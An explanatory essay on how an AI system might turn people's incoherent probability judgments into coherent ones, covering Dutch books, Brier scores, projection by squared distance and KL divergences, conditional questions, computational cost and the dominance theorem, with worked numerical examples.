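# Which coherent beliefs should an AI extract from incoherent human judgments?

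## What makes human judgments incoherent, and why must an AI choose how to repair them?

People often make judgments about what is likely, preferable or right that contradict one another, usually without noticing. An AI that learns from these judgments, or acts on them for someone, has to decide which consistent view to attribute to the person. Replacing inconsistent judgments with consistent ones is called coherentization, or repair. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers were working on it well before today's language models existed. Probabilities are the easiest place to start because they must obey exact rules.

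### Credences and the coherent set

In this field, an event is anything that will either happen or not, such as rain in Boston tomorrow. A person's credence in an event is their degree of belief that it will happen, written as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, avoids calling these numbers "subjective probabilities" because the phrase suggests that they already obey the laws of probability. One of his imaginary influenza experts breaks these laws by giving 50% to a pandemic in a certain year and 10% to no pandemic that year. He also distinguishes the credence a person holds from the credence they report, since a poor method of asking can make the two differ.

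A set of credences is coherent if some single probability distribution could produce all of them. Hess and Levine (2024) define this formally in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. Credences q₁ to qₙ in events E₁ to Eₙ are coherent when there is a probability measure P with qᵢ = P(Eᵢ) for every i. To check this by hand, one can list every way things could turn out and give each outcome a weight of zero or more, so that the weights total 1. The probability of an event is then the sum of the weights of the outcomes in which it happens. The credences are coherent if some choice of weights reproduces all of them.

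A person might think that, in a race with several candidates, A has a 50% chance of winning, B has a 40% chance, and there is a 70% chance that one of the two wins. Only one candidate can win, so the chance that A or B wins must be the sum of their separate chances, which is 90%. The person said 70%, so their answers conflict by 20 points.

One can remove the conflict by keeping any two answers and changing the third. Keeping A and B raises "A or B" to 90%. Keeping A and "A or B" lowers B to 20%, and keeping B and "A or B" lowers A to 30%. So "A or B" ends up at either 90% or 70%, depending on which answers one trusts.

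The coherent set for a list of questions contains all the coherent ways to answer them. Here, it contains every triple (a, b, a + b) in which a and b are at least 0 and add up to no more than 1. In three dimensions, these triples form a triangle with corners at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which are the three possible outcomes written as zeros and ones. The person's answers, (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), lie off the triangle. For longer lists of questions, the coherent set is a convex polytope, a many-sided solid without dents, whose corners are still the possible outcomes.

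### What incoherence costs

The classic argument against incoherent credences is about betting. Someone whose credence in A is 50% should regard 50p as a fair price, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays £1 if A happens. If an opponent sells the person in the example a ticket on A for 50p and a ticket on B for 40p, and buys from them a ticket on "A or B" for 70p, the person has paid 90p and received 70p. If A happens, they collect £1 on one ticket and owe £1 on another, and the same goes for B. If neither happens, no ticket pays, so they lose 20p in every case. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the person's own credences but together certain to lose them money.

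Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a set of credences is coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it, meaning no set of bets at prices matching those credences that loses in every outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) presents the theorem as a test that doesn't require knowing what later happens. If the credences come from a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, so no combination of bets can lose in every outcome. The converse has a geometrical proof. If the person's credences, plotted as a point, lie outside the set of coherent credences, a flat surface can separate the point from the set, because the set is convex. The direction perpendicular to that surface determines how much an opponent should bet on each event, and on which side. Every outcome is a corner of the coherent set and so lies across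 the surface from the person's point, which means the opponent profits whatever happens.

The size of the sure loss is informative even if nobody places the bets. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee per unit staked. The person in the example loses 20p on three £1 tickets, or about 6.7p per pound. One language model in the paper's experiments gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two neighbouring ranges of a stock's return, but 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The model's joint figure was too high, unlike the person's, which was too low, and an opponent could guarantee a profit of about 1.1p per pound.

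A person can be safe from every Dutch book and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%, and who is still coherent. Measuring accuracy requires knowing the outcomes, and the usual measure is the Brier score. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) write it in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* as the average of (pᵢ − Yᵢ)² over n questions, where pᵢ is the stated probability and Yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

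The Brier scores of the original answers and of the three simple repairs are these:

| Answers for A, B, "A or B" | Score if A happens | Score if B happens | Score if neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 70% (original) | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| 50%, 40%, 90% | 0.140 | 0.207 | 0.407 |
| 50%, 20%, 70% | 0.127 | 0.327 | 0.260 |
| 30%, 40%, 70% | 0.247 | 0.180 | 0.247 |

Each repair is more accurate than the original answers in two outcomes and less accurate in the third. Making these answers coherent therefore does not guarantee that they become more accurate, and the result depends on which answer changes.

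People whose probability judgments are more coherent also tend to be more accurate. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, gave forecasters in three tournaments a questionnaire on the rules of probability, and those who scored higher on it also forecast better. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, found a similar link among poker players. These findings help in deciding whom to trust, but not in deciding which of one person's contradictory answers to change.

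### How common incoherence is, and where it comes from

Human probability judgments are normally incoherent. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 Americans who had judged, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Biden and Trump were to win various states. An "and" judgment breaks the rules if it is higher than either of its parts, and 58.5% of them were. An "or" judgment breaks the rules if it is lower than either of its parts, and 57.5% were. The "or" test is lenient, since the person with 50%, 40% and 70% would pass it because 70% is higher than both parts. The chances people gave Trump and Biden in the same state added up to a total that differed from 100% by about 25 points on average.

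People's estimates are similarly incoherent for other kinds of question. In Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird's *The Probabilities of Unique Events* (2012), 39 people estimated the chances of real future events such as President Obama's re-election. On average they gave 42% to global temperatures reaching a point of no return within 100 years, and 44% to that happening and the United States also signing the Kyoto Protocol. *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment* (Osherson, Lane and colleagues, 2001) reports that no judge in its study gave coherent estimates about the weather.

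Professional training doesn't prevent incoherence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, asked 50 British intelligence analysts for the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four tribes. The detainee belonged to exactly one, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They averaged 154% in one group and 177% in another. The group with the higher total had just learned a technique that intelligence agencies recommend for weighing hypotheses. The same analysts also judged how likely the detainee was to be friendly or hostile, categories that each covered two of the tribes. Those two probabilities added up to 98% and 95% in the two groups. An AI that asked only the friendly-or-hostile question would have judged these analysts nearly coherent.

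Mandel and colleagues had predicted the pattern from support theory, according to which a probability judgment reflects how much evidence comes to mind for a hypothesis compared with its alternative. Splitting a hypothesis into named parts tends to raise the total probability people assign to it. In the A/B example, the person may have thought of more reasons when asked about each candidate separately than when asked about the pair.

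Psychologists have several rival accounts of why people's probability judgments are incoherent. Imannezhad and colleagues describe one in which people hold coherent probabilities but report them with random noise, and another in which people estimate from a sample of memories, relying on a prior expectation when the sample is small. A third family of models uses the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person answers the next. Khemlani and colleagues propose a cruder process, in which people asked about two events together often choose a figure between their two separate estimates.

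These accounts disagree about whether people have a coherent belief for an AI to recover. If the noise account is right, they do, and an AI could try to infer it from their contradictory answers. If people make up a compromise figure on the spot, there may be no such belief. Error rates cannot show which account is right, because researchers designed them all to produce roughly these kinds of errors.

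### What an AI could be trying to extract

This problem arises for AI systems in at least three settings. The first is pooling expert forecasts, where the result may be published in a report or used to decide how to spend a research budget. The second is training, where developers adjust language models using people's choices between pairs of answers. These choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The third is acting for a user as an assistant.

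Suppose the person in the example asks an assistant whether to pay £20 for a contract that pays £100 if neither A nor B happens. If the probability of "A or B" is 70%, the contract is worth £30 to them and the assistant should recommend buying it, but if the probability is 90%, the contract is worth only £10 and the assistant should advise against it. An assistant that leaves the person's answers as they are still makes this choice, because its advice depends on which answer it happens to look up.

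Much of the newest work repairs language models' forecasts rather than people's. These forecasts do need repair. Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models and found that betting against them could guarantee average profits of between 0.2p and 20p per pound. The mathematics is the same for people, but a result about how models err is only indirect evidence about how people err.

What counts as a good repair depends on what "extracting" a belief means, and there are three things it could mean.

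An AI might be trying to describe what the person believes. It then succeeds if its description matches the person's mind, regardless of whether A or B happens. But Pettigrew is concerned with people who are "genuinely incoherent", whose contradictions are in their credences and not only in their reports. Any coherent set of numbers misdescribes these people to some degree.

The AI might instead be trying to produce the most accurate forecast it can from what the person said. It then treats the person's answers as evidence about the world, like readings from a slightly faulty instrument, and may correct them as far as the evidence warrants. The Brier score is a fair test of how well the AI does this, but not of how well it describes the person's beliefs, since a forecast could score very well and still differ greatly from what the person thinks.

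The AI might instead try to extract the beliefs the person would accept on reflection. Hess and Levine observe that someone who learns that their beliefs are incoherent may want to move to the closest coherent ones. But the person may also remember something they had left out and move further from their original beliefs.

A method can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. If the person thought carefully about A and about B, but gave 70% for "A or B" without adding the two, the best coherent description of their beliefs is probably 50% for A, 40% for B and 90% for "A or B". But if outsiders win three in ten races of this sort, which the person doesn't know, 70% is the better forecast for "A or B". And when the assistant points out that 90% leaves only a 10% chance for all the other candidates, the person might decide that this is too low and settle on 40%, 35% and 75%. So 90%,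 70% and 75% are all defensible figures for "A or B", and none of them is a mistake about probability.

Similarly, *Probability Contracts* (Matta et al., 2026) separates a language model's structural coherence from the faithfulness and usefulness of its probabilities.

We cannot choose among such figures by coherence alone, because infinitely many sets of figures are coherent. Every point of the triangle passes de Finetti's test, including those that give A no chance. Yuan and colleagues give a two-question example in which a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These figures contradict each other, since anyone who wins by at least 5% also wins by at least 1%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both answers if the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%,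 it makes the first answer wrong when it had been right.

Requiring the smallest possible change rules out many repairs, but "smallest" needs a definition. One option is to count the total percentage points by which the answers move. In the A/B example, we can remove the 20-point conflict by lowering A, lowering B and raising "A or B" by any amounts that add up to 20. Changing a single answer by 20 points counts the same as lowering A by 5, lowering B by 5 and raising "A or B" by 10. On this measure, infinitely many repairs tie for the smallest change, and they put "A or B" anywhere from 70% to 90%.

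## How does projection find the nearest coherent beliefs?

Projection replaces a person's answers with the closest coherent ones. Squared distance is one way to define "closest". It breaks the tie between the smallest repairs by squaring each change before adding them up. Moving a single answer by 20 points gives a total of 400, moving three answers by 5, 5 and 10 points gives 150, and moving all three by 6⅔ points gives about 133, the lowest total. This equal split lowers A to 43.3% and B to 33.3%, and raises "A or B" to 76.7%.

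### From possible outcomes to a repaired answer

Projection starts with a list of every possible outcome. Each outcome assigns 1 to the events that happen in it and 0 to those that don't.

| Event | A wins | B wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "A or B" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, but only these three can occur. The coherent answers are exactly those that some weighting of the outcomes produces, so a computer can search over the weights without checking the laws of probability separately.

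One then chooses a divergence, which measures how far a candidate set of answers lies from the person's. Pettigrew prefers this word to "distance" because the divergence from x to y can differ from the divergence from y to x. The last step is to find the weights that make the divergence as small as possible. Hess and Levine write the whole procedure as

L*(q) = min over coherent p of [ℓ(p₁, q₁) + … + ℓ(pₙ, qₙ)],

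where q is the list of the person's answers, p is a candidate list and ℓ is the divergence for a single answer. The minimum, L*(q), is zero if the answers were already coherent, and otherwise says how incoherent they were.

With squared distance, ℓ(p, q) = (p − q)². In the A/B example, the quantity to minimise is

(a − 0.5)² + (b − 0.4)² + (a + b − 0.7)².

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a + b = 1.2 and a + 2b = 1.1. The solution is a = 13/30 and b = 1/3, which are the 43.3% and 33.3% above. The square root of the minimum is the incoherence distance, about 0.115.

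Longer lists need a computer. Hess and Levine's algorithm starts with equal weights and shifts weight between outcomes for as long as this reduces the total. In the example, it would start with A and B at 33.3% and "A or B" at 66.7%. All three figures are too low, A's by the most. Moving weight from "neither" to A while leaving B unchanged reduces the total fastest. After a shift of 10 points, no further shift reduces the total, and the algorithm has reached the same answer as the algebra.

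Hess and Levine prove that there is exactly one nearest set of coherent answers if the divergence ℓ meets three conditions and at least one coherent candidate has a finite total. The divergence must be zero only when the two numbers are equal. It must not jump upwards at the limit of a sequence of candidates, which ensures that a minimum exists. And it must be strictly convex, meaning that the divergence at the midpoint between two candidates is less than the average of their divergences. This rules out ties, because if two coherent candidates tied for nearest, their midpoint would be nearer than either, and it would also be coherent because the coherent set is convex. Counting percentage points fails the third condition, so the midpoint between two tied repairs is tied with them.

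The equal split in the A/B example reflects the assumption that all three answers are equally trustworthy. If an AI had reason to trust the answers about A and B twice as much, it could double the penalty for changing them, which would give 45% for A, 35% for B and 80% for "A or B". It could also lock an answer by making the penalty for changing it infinite, which Hess and Levine's conditions allow. Locking A and B raises "A or B" to 90%. So the repairs that change only one answer are also projections, based on extreme assumptions about which answers to trust.

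### Measuring change by odds

Minimizing squared distance can turn an unlikely event into an impossible one. *Coherent Approximation of Distributed Expert Assessments* (Jones, 2011) gives the example of three events, exactly one of which will happen, with stated probabilities of 20%, 70% and 70%. The total is 60 points too high, so minimizing squared distance subtracts 20 points from each and leaves 0%, 50% and 50%. Jones objects that going from 20% to 0% is a much bigger change of mind than going from 70% to 50%. Someone at 20% would accept a bet on the event at odds of 4 to 1, but someone at 0% would refuse it at any odds.

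The usual alternative is binary Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Hess and Levine trace to Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2010), in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments*. For a candidate p and a stated answer q, it is

f(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If the surprise at an outcome is minus the logarithm of the probability one gave it, f is the extra surprise to expect from forecasting q when the true probability is p. The derivative of f with respect to p is

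ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of the event, so the derivative is the change in the logarithm of the odds. Binary KL therefore balances changes in log-odds, rather than changes in percentage points as squared distance does.

In the A/B example, setting the derivatives to zero means that the odds of A and of B must both fall by some factor k, while the odds of "A or B" rise by the same factor. The person's original odds are 1 for A, 2/3 for B and 7/3 for "A or B". After the change, the probabilities of A and B must add up to that of "A or B":

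1/(1 + k) + 2/(2 + 3k) = 7k/(3 + 7k).

This simplifies to 21k³ = 29k + 12, so k is about 1.344. The repaired answers are 42.7%, 33.2% and 75.8%, within a percentage point of those from squared distance. The results differ more for Jones's three events, where binary KL gives about 8%, 46% and 46%, and the unlikely event stays possible.

### When the choice of divergence matters

The choice of distance measure makes a larger difference for Amira, Pettigrew's influenza expert, who gives 50% to a pandemic and 10% to no pandemic. Her answers total 60% instead of 100%. Minimising squared distance adds 20 points to each, giving 70% and 30%. Pettigrew compares this with generalized KL divergence, which sums p ln(p/q) − p + q over the answers. Minimising it rescales the answers by a common factor, so both are divided by 0.6, giving 83% and 17%.

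For any list of m events of which exactly one must happen, squared distance adds (1 − total)/m to each credence, while generalized KL rescales, dividing each credence by the total. The squared-distance formula needs adjusting if it would push a credence below zero. On a graph, Amira's credences are a point, and the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Squared distance moves the point to the line by the shortest route, at a right angle. Rescaling moves it along the ray from (0, 0) through the point. Since Amira's total is below 100%, rescaling gives the more opinionated result. When the total is above 100%, squared distance does. For example, credences of 90% and 60% become 65% and 35% under squared distance, but 60% and 40% after rescaling.

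Binary KL gives Amira yet another answer, 75% and 25%. It differs from generalized KL because it also counts what each answer implies about the opposite event. Amira's 10% for no pandemic implies 90% for a pandemic, so she has in effect given a pandemic both 50% and 90%. Those are odds of 1 and 9, and their geometric mean is odds of 3, or 75%. Jones sees a case for either method. Rescaling ignores half of what a person's answers imply, but if the answers are incoherent, we already know some of those implications are wrong, and it may be unfair to hold the person to them.

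The table shows what each divergence does to the two examples. "Reversed binary KL" swaps p and q in the formula for binary KL.

| Divergence | A | B | "A or B" | Amira: pandemic | Amira: none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 50% | 40% | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| Squared distance | 43.3% | 33.3% | 76.7% | 70% | 30% |
| Binary KL | 42.7% | 33.2% | 75.8% | 75% | 25% |
| Reversed binary KL | 42.5% | 33.2% | 75.7% | 70% | 30% |
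| Generalized KL | 44.1% | 35.3% | 79.4% | 83.3% | 16.7% |

Depending on the divergence, the repairs of the A/B answers differ by less than four points, and the repairs of Amira's answers by more than thirteen. Her repair has to close a 40-point gap by changing only two answers, and one of them is near 0%, where a few points change the odds a lot. An AI that repaired mostly small contradictions could probably use any of these divergences. With contradictions like Amira's, the choice could determine whether a health agency hears that the odds of a pandemic are about 2 to 1 or 5 to 1.

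Reversing the divergence matters most when someone is nearly certain. Hess and Levine take three events, exactly one of which will happen, with stated probabilities of 10%, 60% and 99%. Binary KL changes these to 1%, 11% and 89%, and reversed binary KL changes them to 4%, 30% and 66%. Binary KL lowers the log-odds of all three by the same amount. On that scale, the drop from 99% to 89% is as large as the drop from 60% to 11%, so an extreme answer keeps most of its influence. Reversed binary KL instead equalizes the change in probability divided by p(1 − p), where p is the new probability. The 99% answer then loses 33 points, slightly more than the 30 points the 60% answer loses.

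The two directions also differ when someone answers 0% or 100%. Binary KL becomes infinite if the repair changes such an answer at all. If a person is 100% sure of A and 100% sure of B, which can't both be true, every coherent candidate has an infinite total, so the method can't pick one. Reversed binary KL gives 50% each. It becomes infinite when a repair turns an uncertain answer into a certain one.

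Hess and Levine recommend binary KL for someone who is correcting their own forecasts and expects to be scored by the logarithmic rule, because it guarantees an improvement in that score. They recommend the reversed form for combining independent sources of information, where it gives the maximum likelihood estimate. Jones arrives at the reversed form by a different argument. A person who gives B 40% has told us only that their probability distribution belongs to the family of distributions in which B has 40%. Each answer defines a family in this way, and Jones looks for the distribution with the smallest total distance to all of them. For yes-or-no events, this is the same as minimising reversed binary KL.

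### Panels of experts and conditional questions

Osherson and colleagues used projection on individuals in 2001, looking for the probability distribution nearest to each student's estimates about the weather. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, extended the idea to a panel whose members judge different but overlapping events, some of them logically complex. Even if each expert is coherent, the combined list probably isn't. Their rule, known as the coherent approximation principle, is to choose the coherent answers closest to the whole list. Jones writes it as choosing the weights λ that minimise

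‖P − Xλ‖²,

where P is the list of everyone's answers and X is a table of zeros and ones like the one above. If two experts answer the same question, X has two identical rows, and the repair must give both the same number.

The experts can answer different questions, since the sum includes only the answers they gave. This is useful because even experts may prefer to judge only some of the events, as *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* points out.

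Hess and Levine's midpoint argument fails for conditional questions, because the average of two coherent sets of answers can be incoherent. Suppose someone says that the chance of a power cut is 90% if there is a storm, 10% if there is a heatwave, and 80% if there is either. These answers are coherent if storms are seven times as likely as heatwaves and the two never coincide. The answers 10%, 90% and 80% are also coherent, if heatwaves are seven times as likely as storms and the two again never coincide. But the average of the two sets, 50%, 50% and 80%, is incoherent. If the chance is 50% for each condition, the chance given "storm or heatwave" can't exceed 66.7%, even if storms and heatwaves sometimes coincide.

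The dents arise because a conditional probability is a ratio. If p is the chance of a power cut given a storm, coherence requires that

P(power cut and storm) = p × P(storm).

Both p and P(storm) are unknown, so the constraint multiplies two unknowns together and is not linear. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, get round this by searching over probability distributions on the outcomes, each of which implies an answer to every conditional question whose condition has some chance of happening. They minimise

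P(H₁) f(p₁, q₁) + … + P(Hₙ) f(pₙ, qₙ),

where Hᵢ is the condition in question i and f is binary KL. An error in a conditional answer thus counts in proportion to how likely its condition is. This total is convex in the distribution even though the set of coherent answers isn't, and it always has a minimum.

The repaired answers are unique if every condition has a positive probability at the minimum. If some condition ends up with probability zero, the answers that depend on it are not yet determined, and the method runs again on those questions alone. With n questions, this takes at most n − 1 extra rounds. The repair can also shrink the total by making an awkward condition less likely, even if the person never said how likely it was.

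Capotorti and colleagues apply the method to answers given as ranges. For example, someone puts the chance of C at 10–30% if A happens, 20–40% if B happens, and 60–80% if at least one of them happens. These ranges are incoherent because if the first two chances are within their ranges, the third can be at most 52.3%. The method widens the first two ranges to about 12–41% and 26–54%, and lowers the third to 49–65%.

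### What projection costs to compute

The running time of Hess and Levine's algorithm grows roughly in proportion to n × N × log(N/ε), where n is the number of questions, N is the number of possible outcomes and ε is the permitted error. The number of outcomes is more likely to be a problem than the number of questions, because each additional logically independent event doubles it. If a questionnaire asks which of two candidates will win each of 20 states, and includes some questions about combinations of states, there are just over a million possible outcomes. *Probable Probabilities* considers 300 simple propositions, which have about 10⁹⁰ combinations, and says that 300 is far too few to describe many real problems.

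Jones shows that when each question is about a single outcome, a formula gives the squared-distance repair directly, and the computation grows with the number of questions instead of the number of outcomes. In an example from Kotawala's *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), language models estimated the chances that each of four sectors would produce the year's largest IPO by an American AI startup. Each model saw only one sector, and their estimates added up to 250%. The repair subtracts a quarter of the excess, 37.5 percentage points, from each estimate.

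For more complicated lists, Jones proposes dividing the outcomes into groups for which the formula works and then coordinating the results. This produces coherent beliefs, but not always the nearest ones. He also describes an earlier compromise between projection and simple averaging, which needs even less computation but usually leaves some incoherence. For conditional questions, *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets* (Baioletti and Capotorti, 2023) uses mixed integer programming, a type of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. The memory it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while methods based on probabilistic satisfiability need an exponential amount. However, mixed integer programs can still take very long to solve.

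Another way to limit the computation is to divide the questions into small groups of linked questions and repair each group separately. A group of five questions has at most 32 outcomes, so repairing a hundred such groups is easy, whereas all 500 questions together could have more outcomes than any computer could store. But Kotawala proves that this method is certain to make the whole list coherent only if no constraint links one group to another.

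Suppose the person in the A/B example also gives a 20% chance that neither candidate wins. One group contains A, B and "A or B", and another contains "A or B" and "neither". Repairing the first group by squared distance puts "A or B" at 76.7%. The two probabilities in the second group, 70% and 20%, should add up to 100%, and repairing them the same way puts "A or B" at 75%, so the two repairs give different probabilities for "A or B".

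The solution is to repair the groups in turn, each time starting from the latest figures. Repairing the first group gives 43.3% for A, 33.3% for B and 76.7% for "A or B", with "neither" still at 20%. Repairing the second group raises "A or B" to 78.3% and "neither" to 21.7%. Returning to the first group gives 43.9%, 33.9% and 77.8%. The figures settle at 44% for A, 34% for B, 78% for "A or B" and 22% for "neither", the same result as projecting all four answers at once. When the constraints are inequalities, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be likelier than A, repairing the groups in turn can end at a coherent point that isn't the nearest. Kotawala uses the Boyle–Dykstra algorithm, which keeps track of the earlier corrections and converges to the nearest point.

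Kotawala also measured how often coherent forecasts become incoherent when combined. He made each of four language models' forecasts coherent, then assembled new sets of answers by taking each answer from a randomly chosen model. The new sets were incoherent in 94% of cases where exactly one event had to happen, and in 33% of cases about an event of the form "A and B". With a stronger panel that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, 97.8% of the exactly-one sets were incoherent, although the average incoherence distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072. A person's answers may conflict less because they all come from one mind, but people may also think about related questions on different days or with different information in mind.

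Projection removed the incoherence in about a millisecond per set. When Kotawala asked a language model to reconcile the answers instead, 15 of 100 sets still had an incoherence distance above 0.05, and 7 became more incoherent. Kotawala acknowledges that the comparison favours projection, because projection received a list of the constraints while the language model had to work them out from the wording.

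For an AI that works from conversations or documents, identifying the constraints may be the harder task. Yuan and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having Claude Opus 4.7 write related questions whose logical links are known in advance. For each original question, it writes the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain of increasingly general events. Projection can remove every contradiction within the resulting group, but contradictions between two original questions can survive because those questions are in different groups. Missing links also make people look more coherent than they are. Andrews and Sarkar found that language models' measured incoherence rose when the events had richer logical relationships.

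### Why the list of questions matters

The result of projection depends on which questions someone asked. If the person in the A/B example had answered only the questions about A and B, their answers would have been coherent, so A would have stayed at 50%. Including their 70% for "A or B" lowers A to 43.3%.

Asking an extra question can change the result of projection even when the answer adds no information. Someone who gives "A or B" a 70% chance has already implied a 30% chance for "neither". If they also state that 30%, squared distance counts the same opinion twice, so projection moves the other answers further to fit it.

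| Answers given | A | B | "A or B" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 40% | 50% | 40% | 90% (implied) | 10% (implied) |
| Also "A or B" 70% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 76.7% | 23.3% (implied) |
| Also "neither" 30% | 42% | 32% | 74% | 26% |

Asking for the same opinion in several forms gives that opinion more weight. An assistant that chooses its own follow-up questions could therefore change the belief it attributes to someone without learning anything new about them.

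Hess and Levine call the missing property content invariance. In their example, a meteorologist gives a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds. This already implies a 30% chance of sun, so the result shouldn't depend on whether the meteorologist also says so. They restore the property by comparing the candidate with everything an expert's answers imply, then dividing by the number of comparisons so that experts who say more don't gain influence. Counting every implication can take a lot of computation. An expert who gives a probability for each letter of the alphabet has implied one for all 67 million sets of letters, so Hess and Levine also offer a version that uses only the smallest events. The correction can be large. In an example with two experts and four outcomes, one event gets 25% under binary KL when only the stated answers count, 42% with the smallest events and 46% with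 every implication.

This remedy requires each expert to be coherent, because incoherent answers can imply more than one probability for a further event. The person in the A/B example, for instance, has implied both 10% and 30% for "neither".

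## Why does projection improve accuracy, and when can it fail?

Projection can make a person's answers more accurate whichever outcome occurs, even though it adds no information about the world. In the A/B example, minimising squared distance changes 50%, 40% and 70% to 43.3%, 33.3% and 76.7%. The table gives the Brier scores before and after projection. The bottom row sums the three scores rather than averaging them.

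| Question | If A happens | If B happens | If neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 → 0.321 | 0.250 → 0.188 | 0.250 → 0.188 |
| B | 0.160 → 0.111 | 0.360 → 0.444 | 0.160 → 0.111 |
| "A or B" | 0.090 → 0.054 | 0.090 → 0.054 | 0.490 → 0.588 |
| Total | 0.500 → 0.487 | 0.700 → 0.687 | 0.900 → 0.887 |

The total falls by 0.0133, the square of the incoherence distance, in every outcome. None of the three repairs that change a single answer does this.

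### The dominance theorem

One set of answers dominates another if it scores better in every possible outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* that every incoherent set of answers is dominated by some coherent set, and that nothing dominates a coherent set.

Their theorem covers every proper scoring rule, meaning one under which people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper. Someone with a credence of 60% expects a score of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.2425 if they report 65%, and calculus shows that honest reporting is best at every credence. Absolute error isn't proper, because the same person would expect an error of 0.48 from reporting 60% and 0.47 from reporting 65%, so they could improve their expected score by exaggerating.

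De Finetti had already proved the theorem for the Brier score. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, he thought of the score as a practical penalty. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that such scores measure how far credences are from the truth. On this reading, incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate, whether or not anyone bets on them.

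For the Brier score, the proof is a piece of school geometry. Plot the person's answers as a point q, their projection as p, and any possible outcome as v, a list of zeros and ones. If v happens, the summed Brier score of q is the squared distance from q to v. Expanding it gives

|q − v|² = |q − p|² + |p − v|² + 2(q − p)·(p − v).

The last term can't be negative. The points p and v are both in the coherent set, which is convex, so the straight line between them is in the set too. If the angle at p between the directions to q and v were less than 90°, a short step from p towards v would lead to a coherent point nearer to q. But p is already the nearest, so the angle is at least 90° and the last term is at least zero. Therefore

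|p − v|² ≤ |q − v|² − |q − p|².

Whatever happens, the score falls by at least the squared incoherence distance. In the A/B example, the projection lies inside the triangle, so the angle is 90° for all three outcomes and the score always falls by the same amount. If the projection lies on the edge of the coherent set, the score can fall by more for some outcomes. The forecaster who gave a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5% could set both to 45%. This would lower the summed score by 0.105 if the candidate wins by between 1% and 5%, and by 0.005 otherwise.

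Other proper scores need a different measure of distance. Write s(1, x) for the score of an answer x if the event happens and s(0, x) for its score if the event doesn't. Then define

φ(x) = −x s(1, x) − (1 − x) s(0, x),

which is minus the score that someone with credence x expects. For a proper score, φ is strictly convex, so its graph lies above all its tangents. The matching divergence is the height of the graph at y above the tangent at x:

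d(y, x) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x).

Mathematicians call this a Bregman divergence. If y is the outcome, 1 or 0, then d(y, x) equals the score of x apart from a constant that doesn't depend on x. The Brier score gives φ(x) = x² − x, and the divergence is (y − x)². The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened, leads to binary KL. The argument about stepping from p towards v still works, and adding up the divergences over all the questions gives

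d(v, p) ≤ d(v, q) − d(p, q).

The logarithmic score is infinite for someone who was certain and wrong. A person who is 100% sure of both A and B, which can't both be true, therefore gets an infinite score whatever happens. Their answers have no nearest coherent pair under binary KL, but the theorem still holds, because any coherent pair without a 0% or 100%, such as 50% for each, dominates them.

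No other answers can dominate a coherent set. Coherent answers come from a probability distribution, and a proper score is defined so that they have the lowest expected score under that distribution. Any other answers have a higher expected score, so they must do worse in at least one outcome.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to the total, not to each question. In the table, the repair makes the answer about A worse if A happens, the answer about B worse if B happens, and the answer about "A or B" worse if neither does. A user who only wants to know about A can therefore get a worse answer from the repair.

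*Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves that no other method can avoid the problem without information about outcomes. The original answer to a question might have been exactly right, with all the error in the other answers. If so, moving it from q to g raises its expected Brier score by (g − q)². For example, if A really has a 50% chance, lowering the answer from 50% to 43.3% raises its expected score by 0.0044. We can't rule out from the answers alone that the original answer was exactly right, unless the event is logically certain or impossible. Kato mentions a commercial AI model that gave a question and its opposite probabilities adding up to 119%. At least one was too high, but we can't tell which from the two numbers alone.

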